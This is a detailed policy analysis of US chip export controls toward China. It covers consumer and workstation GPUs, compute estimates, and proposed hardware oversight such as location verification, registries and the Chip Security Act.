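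An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* mentions distillation only from DeepSeek's own reasoning models. Outsiders can't tell from a finished model's scores how much distillation contributed, and any help from American models would make the chips look more productive than they were.

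**Domestic chips.** Huawei's Ascend is the largest alternative in the table that Chinese firms can buy without American permission. The TeleChat3 models show that it can handle very large-scale pre-training, although Huawei co-wrote the report on them and has an interest in the result. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025, however, that DeepSeek had dropped plans to train its next model on Ascend chips because of unstable performance and slow communication between chips. DeepSeek's models seem to fit Ascend better for inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's system of 384 linked Ascend chips, uses DeepSeek's own H800 setup as the reference for moving DeepSeek's models to Ascend.

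Supply is the main obstacle. Chinese production of AI chips doubled in 2026 but still fell short of what the largest technology companies wanted, according to the Financial Times report. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that the company was restricting sales abroad because it could not meet demand at home. Reuters has since reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance will spend part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets on Chinese chips. More of their models will then come from clusters of both kinds, making it even harder for outsiders to tell how much the Nvidia cards contributed.

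## What the evidence means for export controls

Whether a million gaming cards or a stock of ageing A100s matters depends on what a government wants its chip controls to achieve. A control can deny a rival some ability altogether, delay the date when the rival gets it, or preserve a lead in total compute. Officials often do not separate these aims. When the remote-access rule came out in November 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He welcomed it both for keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands, which is denial, and because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

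### Deny, delay or keep a lead

The gap most weakens the use of export controls to deny an ability altogether, although the chips are only part of the reason. By the earlier estimates, the compute needed for a given ability falls a hundredfold in two to seven years, after which a few hundred gaming cards are enough. Openly released models shorten that wait. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users. Anyone can download the model, so limits on chip sales can no longer withhold that ability. A shortage of chips can still limit how often someone uses it, since a thousand such attacks would cost about a million dollars.

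Delay is easier to measure. In November 2026, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang put American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, with roughly seven times the compute. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper figure. A sevenfold compute advantage should produce a longer lead. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, making up a factor of seven takes ln(7) ÷ ln(6) years, or about 13 months; if they improve threefold a year, it takes about 21. Distillation, published methods and rented foreign chips could each explain why the actual lag is shorter, as could Kaplan's point that leading models no longer need the largest runs.

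The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much delay export controls lose because of the gap. The gaming and workstation cards that Chinese companies have bought for AI would add 15 to 21 per cent to the 2 million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to one to two months of algorithmic progress, if the cards are as useful for training as their nominal speed suggests. If all the RTX PRO 5500s that Nvidia could make in 2027, at most 3 million according to Reuters, went to China at once, they would be equivalent to two and a half to four months of progress.

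The lead in total compute is the hardest of the three to erode with weak chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which matches Wang's figure of a sevenfold lead. Adding gaming and workstation cards to China's total but not to the American total would lower the ratio to about six to one. Even 3 million RTX PRO 5500s would equal about 4 per cent of the compute that American buyers probably added in 2026.

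### Does better software make hardware limits futile?

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argue that chips permitted under export controls can train leading models. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, an open model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. It scored as well as the best open models of the time, and Tencent's documentation says it was trained on the H20, then a permitted chip. Gupta and colleagues found that the training code relies on Nvidia's communication library, on a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported only since 2020, and on a way of moving data between chips that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. These features rule out AMD chips and gaming cards but can't distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100, so the claim that Tencent used H20s depends on its own documentation.

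Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence about cost. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but at 16-bit precision the H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's speed. Training DeepSeek-V3 in the same time would have taken about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s, assuming both chips ran at the same share of their nominal speed. At $12,000 each, the H20s would have cost $164 million, about three times as much as the H800s, and drawn nearly four times the power. A company of Tencent's size can pay that for one run, but would find it much harder to do so for every run and experiment.

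Gupta and colleagues also point to general advances that get more out of old hardware, such as mixture-of-experts designs and arithmetic with fewer bits. Most of these help owners of new hardware as well (the performance effect), but a few favour weak chips in particular. For example, Nvidia's drivers used to stop RTX 4090s from exchanging data directly, and in 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp published modified drivers that removed the block. The data no longer had to pass through the computer's main memory, though the speed of the motherboard slot still limited the transfer.

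Their prediction about manufacturers has held up best. They expected chip makers to keep producing cards slightly below whatever threshold was in force, because they valued the Chinese gaming-hardware market at $33 billion. Nvidia has since done so with the RTX 6000D and apparently the RTX PRO 5500. But the RTX PRO 5500 offers only about as much nominal speed per dollar as the H100, a chip from 2022. Some buyers still pay far more for restricted hardware, which suggests that software has not closed the gap between restricted and permitted chips. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports black-market prices of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s.

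Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that export controls would encourage Chinese alternatives, as Fortune (2025) recounts. He has also said that they cut Nvidia's share of China's data-centre market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The think tank IFP replied in October 2025 that Huawei is limited by manufacturing capacity rather than demand, and that Beijing will reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington allows. Events in 2026 mostly support IFP. Huawei restricted sales abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home, and in May Chinese customs stopped approving imports of the RTX 5090 D v2, a gaming card that Nvidia had designed for China, as Peddie reports. Huang may still prove right over a decade, since a protected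 market gives Chinese chip makers money and practice.

Instead of wider hardware controls, Gupta and colleagues propose that the US government identify the uses of AI that threaten public safety, keep tests for them up to date, and train its own models on restricted hardware to see what a rival could do. These steps would help measure the gap but would not slow anyone's AI development.

### Does quantity still decide?

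Those who disagree accept that Chinese firms train good models on weaker chips, but argue that these firms can't get enough chips of any kind. McGuire tests this in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, using assumptions that favour Huawei. The analysis assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, which is double the highest public estimates, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Nvidia makes 4.5 million, 6.75 million and 10.1 million in the same years, and its chips improve faster. On these figures, the chips Huawei makes provide 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

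IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), written while Washington was considering exports of the B30A, compares the two countries instead of the two companies. The B30A has half the B300's performance at about half the price. IFP assumed that American firms would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Chinese firms 167,000, and that three-quarters of the American chips not sold to China would stay in the United States. The table gives the resulting American advantage in compute acquired during 2026. The first column of figures applies if manufacturers can make extra chips for China, and the second applies if every chip for China means one fewer for another buyer.

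| Scenario for 2026 | Supply can grow | Supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, 4% of American chips smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia sells China 45% of planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All American makers sell to China on a large scale | 1.6 | China ahead, 1.1 |

The top figure is far above the sevenfold advantage in Epoch AI's data because it covers one year's purchases under a strict ban, while Epoch AI counts everything since 2022, including the H800s and H20s that China bought legally.

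Since then, the administration has not approved the B30A but has opened a route for the H200. BIS has licensed at most about a million H100-equivalents for China, with no confirmed deliveries. IFP expected Huawei's output to stay roughly flat in 2026, but the Financial Times reports that Chinese production of AI chips doubled. If China makes twice what IFP assumed, the ratio of 31 falls to about 15. IFP also left out gaming and workstation cards. A million of these cards, bought over a year, equal 80,000 to 110,000 B300-equivalents, and adding them to IFP's original assumptions lowers the ratio from 31 to about 20. If every licensed chip were delivered, the ratio would fall to 12.

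These changes shrink the American advantage without threatening it. Smuggling at the rate IFP assumed would reduce the lead more than the gaming and workstation cards do, and large H200 sales could reduce it more than either. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in one year would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, likewise found that H200 sales help Chinese firms offset their shortage in the short term.

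McGuire's account of Chinese policy has held up less well. He thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered better chips, but China's import restrictions continued.

Substitutes also cost more to use. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 24 per cent more than an equally fast one built from B300s. It took server hardware as 71 per cent of a B300 cluster's cost, networking as 19 per cent and energy as 10 per cent. B30A servers cost 1.1 times as much for the same performance, networking twice as much and energy 0.8 times as much:

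0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

Applied to the RTX PRO 5500, the same method gives a much larger penalty. If its TPP is just under 4,800, it does about 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, compared with the B300's 2,500 trillion. Matching one B300 at that precision takes 8.3 cards, which together cost about $95,000, or twice as much as the B300, and draw 3.6 times the power:

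0.71 × 2 + 0.19 × 8.3 + 0.10 × 3.6 = 3.4

This estimate is probably too high, because slow cards can use cheaper network adapters. If networking costs half as much per card, the estimate falls to 2.6. Using total processing performance (TPP), as IFP does for its B300-equivalents, would raise it, because the B300 has a TPP of about 60,000 and matching it would take 12.5 cards. Power may be less of a problem for Chinese buyers than for others, since IFP notes that China has several times America's generating capacity. The cost of the extra engineering is harder to estimate.

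A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 1.5 per cent of the chips China had at the end of 2025, so the evidence does not show that quantity decides whether China can train a particular model. IFP gives a better reason why total compute matters, which is that leading laboratories probably use most of their development compute on research, not on the models they release. A country with more chips can also support more frontier companies and run more copies of its models for longer. On this view, total compute limits how much AI work a country can do, and the weak chips in the gap add only a little to that total.

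### Combining several controls

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes a position between these two. It accepts that controls restrict Chinese companies' compute, but argues that any single point of control becomes less effective as algorithms improve, smuggling routes grow and small models become more useful. It proposes three layers: compute thresholds for training, limits on who may query powerful models and at what scale, and checks on cloud customers. Developers would find it much harder to get round all three layers than one. Allies would also need to adopt the layers together, because developers will look for gaps between national regimes.

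The proposal fits some of the evidence well. Limits on querying American models would hinder distillation, which chip export controls don't address, and the November 2026 rule already puts a version of cloud checks in place. But a Chinese company that trains its own model on RTX PRO 5500s in its own building falls outside every layer, because it rents no computing power, needs no American model, and is not subject to American or European compute thresholds. The layers restrict other routes but not this one, so the question of revising the chip limits remains.

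### What tighter limits would catch

The following table compares some of Nvidia's current cards on the properties that a revised rule could use. The TPP values come from Nvidia's advertised "AI TOPS" and the densities from published die sizes.

| Card | Type | TPP | Performance density | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | gaming | 1,518 | 8.4 | 8 or 16 | 448 |
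| RTX 5070 | gaming | 1,976 | 7.5 | 12 | 672 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | gaming | 2,812 | 7.4 | 16 | 896 |
| RTX 5080 | gaming | 3,602 | 9.5 | 16 | 960 |
| RTX 5090 | gaming | 6,704 | 8.9 | 32 | 1,792 |
| RTX PRO 5000 | workstation | 4,128 | 5.5 | up to 72 | 1,344 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | workstation | about 4,800 or 6,700 | 6.4 or 8.9 | 84 | 1,398 |

No change to these limits would affect chips already in China.

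### A lower TPP ceiling

If BIS halved the ceiling for chips outside data centres from 4,800 to 2,400, it would restrict every card in the table except the RTX 5060 Ti and RTX 5070, including gaming cards that launched at $749 and $999. A buyer would need at least 6.6 permitted cards instead of 3.3 to match an H100's nominal speed, with twice as many connections between them.

The delay would be tiny. If Chinese companies receive the 700,000 RTX PRO 5500s that one buyer projects by the end of 2027, halving the speed of each card would remove about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of China's stock at the end of 2025. Algorithmic progress, at sixfold a year, would make up for that loss in about ten days. Chinese gamers would also lose the upper half of the range, and manufacturers would lose those sales or have to redesign the cards.

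Manufacturers can easily redesign chips to comply with export limits. HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* describes how Nvidia made the RTX 4090D by disabling 56 of the RTX 4090's 512 tensor cores. A manufacturer could also put two slower processors on one card, because the limit on total processing performance (TPP) applies to each chip, and the performance density limit that would restrict small chips doesn't apply outside data centres.

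A proposed amendment to the Senate's defence bill would ban exports of certain very powerful chips to countries of concern (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). This ban would protect the lead in total compute far more than lowering the performance limit for gaming cards would, without affecting gamers.

### Limits on memory and memory bandwidth

Memory separates workstation cards from gaming cards better than speed does. A limit of 32 gigabytes would cover the RTX PRO 5000 and RTX PRO 5500 and none of the gaming cards in the table. It would also make large models harder to run, which is where these cards are most useful. Just storing DeepSeek-V3 in memory at 8 bits per parameter takes at least 8 RTX PRO 5500s, or 21 cards with 32 gigabytes each, and every extra card adds data traffic between cards. The limit would hurt Chinese film studios, engineers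 and scientists who need large-memory cards for ordinary work, as well as Nvidia, whose projected 700,000 sales are worth about $8 billion.

Designers can respond by removing memory, as Nvidia did with the RTX 5090 D v2, which has 24 gigabytes instead of 32 and a narrower memory connection. But buyers can add memory back. Chinese workshops already double the memory of RTX 4090s, and the RTX 5090 D v2 has enough memory connections for 72 gigabytes in principle, the same as the largest RTX PRO 5000. A memory limit would therefore work only if manufacturers also stopped the card from using more memory than it shipped with, in a way that modified firmware couldn't undo.

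A limit on memory bandwidth is harder for workshops to undo by modifying cards, but it restricts gamers more. A limit of 1,000 gigabytes per second would cover both workstation cards and the RTX 5090, while the RTX 5080 would fall just below it. Matching the decoding speed of one H100 would then take 3.5 cards instead of 2.4. Nvidia met the 2025 limit by switching to ordinary graphics memory in the RTX 6000D, as TechRadar's *Nvidia will sell a special version of its most powerful GPU* had reported it would.

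A bandwidth limit would also push manufacturers towards cards that are good for games and poor for AI. Designers could meet the limit by adding a large cache of very fast memory on the chip. AMD's gaming cards have such a cache, which lets games run well with less bandwidth. But a few dozen megabytes of cache does almost nothing for a language model that has to read tens of gigabytes for every token.

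### Caps on quantity

A cap on the total compute sold to one country would directly serve the aim of keeping a lead, and chip designers couldn't avoid it by reducing one property of a chip. BIS has the tools to set such a cap. The remote-access rule adds up TPP across chips, and the January 2026 rule limits shipments of a licensed chip to China to half of what American customers have received.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If Nvidia made 3 million RTX PRO 5500s in 2027 and sold them only in China and the United States, a cap of 50 per cent of American sales would let China have a million, more than the 700,000 one buyer expects by the end of that year. A million of these cards is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. But American customers can buy faster workstation cards and may want very few RTX PRO 5500s, so the cap could cut Chinese deliveries almost to nothing. Nvidia could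 respond by giving the Chinese card the same model number as one that sells well in America. A cap set in total TPP would avoid both problems.

Caps also favour large companies. Tom's Hardware points out that the 50 per cent rule suits Nvidia and AMD, which sell a lot in the United States, and restricts smaller makers that don't. To cap gaming cards, BIS would have to ration a product sold through thousands of shops.

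Nvidia's production plans already act as an informal cap on the supply of workstation cards. Two Reuters sources cited by Stan expect the company to give much of its manufacturing capacity to its Rubin data-centre chips from 2027. Nvidia could reverse that decision whenever workstation cards became more profitable.

### Ending the data-centre distinction

BIS could apply the data-centre limits to every chip. Because small modern dies are dense, every gaming card in the table from the $549 RTX 5070 upwards would fall into the upper tier, which needs a full licence. Each has a TPP above 1,600 and a density above 5.92. The RTX PRO 5000 would fall into the more lenient lower tier because Nvidia runs its large die more slowly.

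Manufacturers couldn't easily design around this. Removing the tensor cores from an RTX 5090 would take away the AI upscaling that many games use, and the card's ordinary graphics units would still do about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second. That gives a TPP of about 3,350 and a density of 4.5, still in the lower tier. The rule would also reach well beyond China, because BIS requires licences for several dozen countries. BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year under the January 2026 rule, but this rule would bring in requests covering a mass-market product.

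Ending the distinction between consumer and data-center chips in export controls would close a real route to AI computing power. A commentator quoted by Asia Times says that many Chinese developers used the RTX 5090D V2 for training and inference because they couldn't get stronger chips. Chinese customs has since blocked that card, so Beijing has done part of what ending the distinction would do, though for the opposite reason.

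The think tank IAPS recommended that BIS keep the distinction between consumer and data-centre chips for now and eventually replace it. It argued that a purely technical definition is very hard to protect against designers who build chips that fall just outside it, and that nobody had proposed a sufficient one. In the meantime, BIS would screen exports through the licence exception for fast consumer chips. It would refuse the exception to listed companies and for any card highly suitable for large AI workloads, and would require exporters to check their customers before using it. Manufacturers would make gaming cards more distinct from data-centre products.

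The RTX PRO 5500 undermines this plan more than it undermines the reasoning behind it. If Nvidia has throttled the card to a TPP just under 4,800, the card needs no exception, so BIS has no chance to refuse one or require customer checks. Nvidia has also moved in the opposite direction from IAPS's advice by putting a gaming chip into a card with enough memory for data-centre work.

IAPS's reason for caution still holds for gaming cards, since no measure of speed can separate them from AI chips without harming ordinary buyers. It is much weaker for workstation cards, because BIS could use memory as a workable dividing line. BIS could keep the distinction for cards with up to 32 gigabytes and require notice for cards with more, whatever their TPP. This would restore the filter IAPS had in mind without burdening gamers, but only until designers and workshops found a way around the memory limit.

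### Checks on buyers

Three companies placed more than half of the 6 million Chinese orders for the RTX PRO 5500 that Reuters counted, so an exporter hardly needs a sophisticated system to notice them. But the exporter has no legal reason to refuse them unless the separate rule on supercomputers applies. Buyer checks therefore depend on one of the other changes first bringing the cards under some form of control.

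Where checks do apply, their record is poor. The guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad may have come too late, since such companies may already have legally bought servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* explains that Chinese buyers of licensed H200s must have their own export compliance procedures. But two senior Democrats in Congress allege, in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), that the Commerce Department approved sales to companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. They also cite reports that the department suspended an investigation of Megaspeed after hearing from Nvidia.

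Checks place almost no burden on gamers, and chip designers cannot avoid them by changing a chip's design. The burden falls on sellers and operators. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, and Downing describes a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota that Nvidia has imposed on its cloud partners. The government also has to pay for enforcement. When IAPS wrote, BIS was asking Congress for $223 million a year, up from $191 million, and IAPS considered the bureau understaffed.

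Buyers who want only a small number of chips can avoid checks at the point of sale. About 240 RTX 5090s have the nominal speed of 100 H100s, and someone could buy that many from shops in several countries without placing an order that looked unusual. The checks can therefore slow the growth of large fleets, which matters if the goal is delay or a lead in total compute, but they can't deny a small group the hardware for a modest training run. They also cover only the first sale, so a card that passes every check can be in another country a month later.

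## What the evidence means for oversight built on hardware

Buyer checks end with the sale, so governments and researchers have proposed ways to keep track of chips afterwards. Some work inside the chip, while others record who owns chips or monitor the places where large numbers of them run. Officials could use them to enforce export controls, check that developers obey rules on large training runs, or verify an international agreement limiting AI development. The proposals differ greatly in how they treat existing hardware.

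### Mechanisms inside the chip

Location verification by signal delay uses the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. The greatest possible distance between them is

d = c × t ÷ 2

where t is the time taken and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays. The method depends on the key staying secret: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

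Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about a comparison of five ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Feldgoise and his colleagues assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and signal-delay checks, one form of geolocation, met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million combinations of conditions, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any of them. CSET still wants inspections to be used for following up suspicious results.

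Time-limited licences go further than location checks because the chip runs normally only while it has a valid licence, which the issuing authority has to renew. A government could use this to disable smuggled chips, or to shrink the world's stock of working chips under an agreement. But whoever issues the licences could also switch off another country's data centres, which gives other governments a strong reason to refuse such chips.

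On-chip metering counts the operations a chip performs, so a developer could use it to prove how large a training run was. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and finds that metering still needs research and development. One design would add 10,000 security blocks to each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors per block. Together the blocks would take up at most half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so space is not the obstacle, but nobody has shown a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

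### Registries, clusters and large sites

A chip registry records each chip's owner and any later sale or retirement. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining a registry with signal-delay checks, since a chip's location is more useful to officials who know where it should be. Starting a registry for new chips would be fairly easy because few companies make them. Registering older chips would be harder because they have often passed through several owners and would first have to be found.

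Cluster registration applies to groups of chips rather than individual ones. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, proposed an international agreement of this kind in 2025. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), owners would have to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and a coalition of states led by the United States and China would monitor it. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, were connected by links faster than 25 Gbps, or worked together on a job.

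MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s equals 48 RTX 4090s by nominal speed. MIRI wanted a limit that ordinary people would never exceed by accident, and few gamers own that many cards. The limit is much stricter than a 2023 American reporting rule, which applied to clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the bit length. President Trump revoked the order containing the rule in January 2025.

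Monitoring of large sites relies on signs that are hard to hide, such as electricity use, heat and cloud companies' billing records. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to evade detection. A large site that uses weak hardware is easier to notice because it draws more power for the same speed.

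| Scheme | What it assumes about the chips | Does it cover chips already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | each holds a key that nobody can copy | some, if owners install the software |
| Time-limited licence | the maker built in a lock | no |
| On-chip metering | the maker built in secure counters | only in a weak form |
| Chip registry | records of ownership are complete | only after a census |
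| Cluster registration | owners declare clusters, or inspectors find them | yes |
| Monitoring of large sites | dangerous training needs a large site | yes |

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would write location checks into American law. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced would require security mechanisms in exported chips listed under 3A090 and 4A090, the regulatory categories for advanced AI chips and the computers containing them. A workstation card with a TPP just under 4,800 is outside 3A090, so the bill would not cover it.

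The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a later version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a mechanism in any covered chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred" abroad. This wording seems to include older chips when they change hands. An A100 that one Malaysian company sells to another after the deadline would apparently need a mechanism, while one that stays with its owner would not. Chips that Chinese firms already hold would be unaffected unless somebody moved them.

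The bill allows inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), so the mechanism need not be inside the chip. Rehman, who notes having no legal experience, objects that the text asks only for "periodic" audits and says inspectors should arrive at random or with very little notice. By CSET's criteria, company statements would be even weaker than periodic audits.

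The chip industry disputes that tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia staff privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The published evidence favours Foster. Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated signal-delay checks on H100s. Avellar lists several methods in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that governments could introduce in about a year, which would fit the Act's deadline.

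The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). According to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and the text was due within days. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of chips in the B300's class to China for at least 18 months.

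Nvidia's only tracking product for chips already in use is Fleet Intelligence, a voluntary program it announced in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). According to Parameter, customers install the program themselves, and it works out locations from network data such as internet addresses. A smuggler has no reason to install it. Even under the Act, companies would hold the location data and inform the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill.

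Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is far above the roughly 500 chips C4ADS could document because it is statistical and includes undetected smuggling. If most of the smuggled chips were as fast as an H100, they would provide at least as much compute as the million gaming and workstation cards that Chinese companies reportedly bought for AI. The Act could therefore shrink one large source of Chinese compute but would not reduce another of similar size.

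### How fast chips without mechanisms lose importance

Suppose that from January 2027 every new AI chip in the world carries a reliable mechanism, such as a location check or a licence. This assumption is generous, since the Act covers only chips outside the United States. By the earlier estimate from Epoch AI's data, the industry will have sold about 52 million H100-equivalents without such a mechanism by then, 32 million of them in 2026. Assume that all of these still work at that point and that a fifth of all chips retire each year, which gives an average life of five years, within Epoch AI's range of three to six.

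After t years, the remaining old chips, in millions of H100-equivalents, are

old = 52 × 0.8^t

If new capacity grows by a factor of g each year, the industry adds 32 × g^i million in year i. The new chips still working after t years are the sum, over every year i from 1 to t, of

32 × g^i × 0.8^(t − i)

The share of compute without a mechanism is the compute in old chips divided by the compute in old and new chips combined. The table shows that share for several growth rates and for an agreement that stops all production at the start of 2027.

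| What happens to production | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | Old chips left after 6 years (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | 11% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 14 |
| New capacity grows 1.5-fold a year | 23% | 6% | 1.8% | 14 |
| New capacity stays at the 2026 level | 37% | 18% | 10% | 14 |
| Production stops | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14 |
| Production stops and owners run chips until they fail | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30 |

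The top row continues the recent trend, which cannot last long because it would mean adding 7.8 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. The gap also closes at slower growth. The same 14 million old chips remain in each of the first four rows, and the gap closes because new chips outnumber them.

If production stops, no chips with mechanisms are added, so every working chip still lacks one six years later. Owners would probably also retire chips more slowly, because most scrap them when they can buy something better. The last row uses the failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 run, at most 9 per cent a year, which leaves 30 million H100-equivalents after six years. If the industry had instead sold chips with mechanisms for two years before the halt, with capacity growing 2.5-fold, the share of capacity without mechanisms would stay at about 11 per cent as long as old and new chips retired at the same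 rate.

Mechanisms are therefore needed most under an agreement to halt production, and would work best if chip makers introduced them years before it. If the industry started in 2029 instead of 2027 and growth stayed at 2.5-fold a year, the stock of chips without mechanisms would be about 300 million H100-equivalents instead of 52 million. Ansari cites an estimate that a metering project begun now would deliver its first chips between mid-2028 and the end of 2030.

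A single country can also fall in the lower rows while the world as a whole falls in the upper ones. Chinese firms have bought few new foreign data-centre chips since the H20 ban, and American law can't require mechanisms in Huawei's products. Most of China's compute could remain without mechanisms for as long as the chips work, even if 99 per cent of the world's compute had them.

The share is also a poor measure of the danger from models of a given ability. The 14 million H100-equivalents left after six years could form 1,400 clusters of 10,000, each large enough for a training run of GPT-4's estimated size. Over the same six years, the old stock shrinks by a factor of 3.8, while the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 729 if it fell threefold each year. The old chips could therefore train more models of that ability than they could at the start. An agreement that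 also slowed research on algorithms would weaken this effect.

The model does not include gaming and workstation cards. If no rule requires mechanisms in them, sales of new cards add to the stock of chips without mechanisms every year, even as old data-centre chips retire.

### Updating, buying back and gathering old chips

A software update is the cheapest way to deal with older chips. IAPS finds that signal-delay checks could run purely as software at fairly low cost. Chipmakers could then require the update before offering repairs or new drivers. That requirement would matter to a large commercial operator, but much less to an owner content with the software already installed. The demonstrations Dorsey mentions also used H100s, which are newer than the A100s and A800s in the older stock.

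Metering chips through an update is possible but weak. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic over its links. Ansari suggests using them for domestic regulation where cloud companies cooperate, but considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner because they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them.

A more secure approach adds hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a separate processor that sits beside an AI chip and controls what the chip may do, housed in a case that reveals or reacts to tampering. According to the paper, companies could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But a technician would have to open every server, so this is realistic only for chips whose location officials already know and whose owners allow access.

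Governments could also buy old chips or exchange them for new ones with built-in oversight mechanisms. Replacing the 2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2023 with B300s would cost about $32 billion to $40 billion, at the earlier estimate of $16,000 to $20,000 for each H100-equivalent, and use about three weeks of the industry's 2026 output. Operators short of electricity might welcome the exchange because it would save power. Exchanging all 52 million H100-equivalents would cost $0.8 trillion to $1 trillion and use more than a year and a half of production at that rate.

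An exchange program needs a supply of new chips, which would end if production halted. A government could then offer only cash, and prices would probably rise as chips became scarce. Whether offered new chips or cash, the owners most likely to give up their chips are those who don't want to hide anything.

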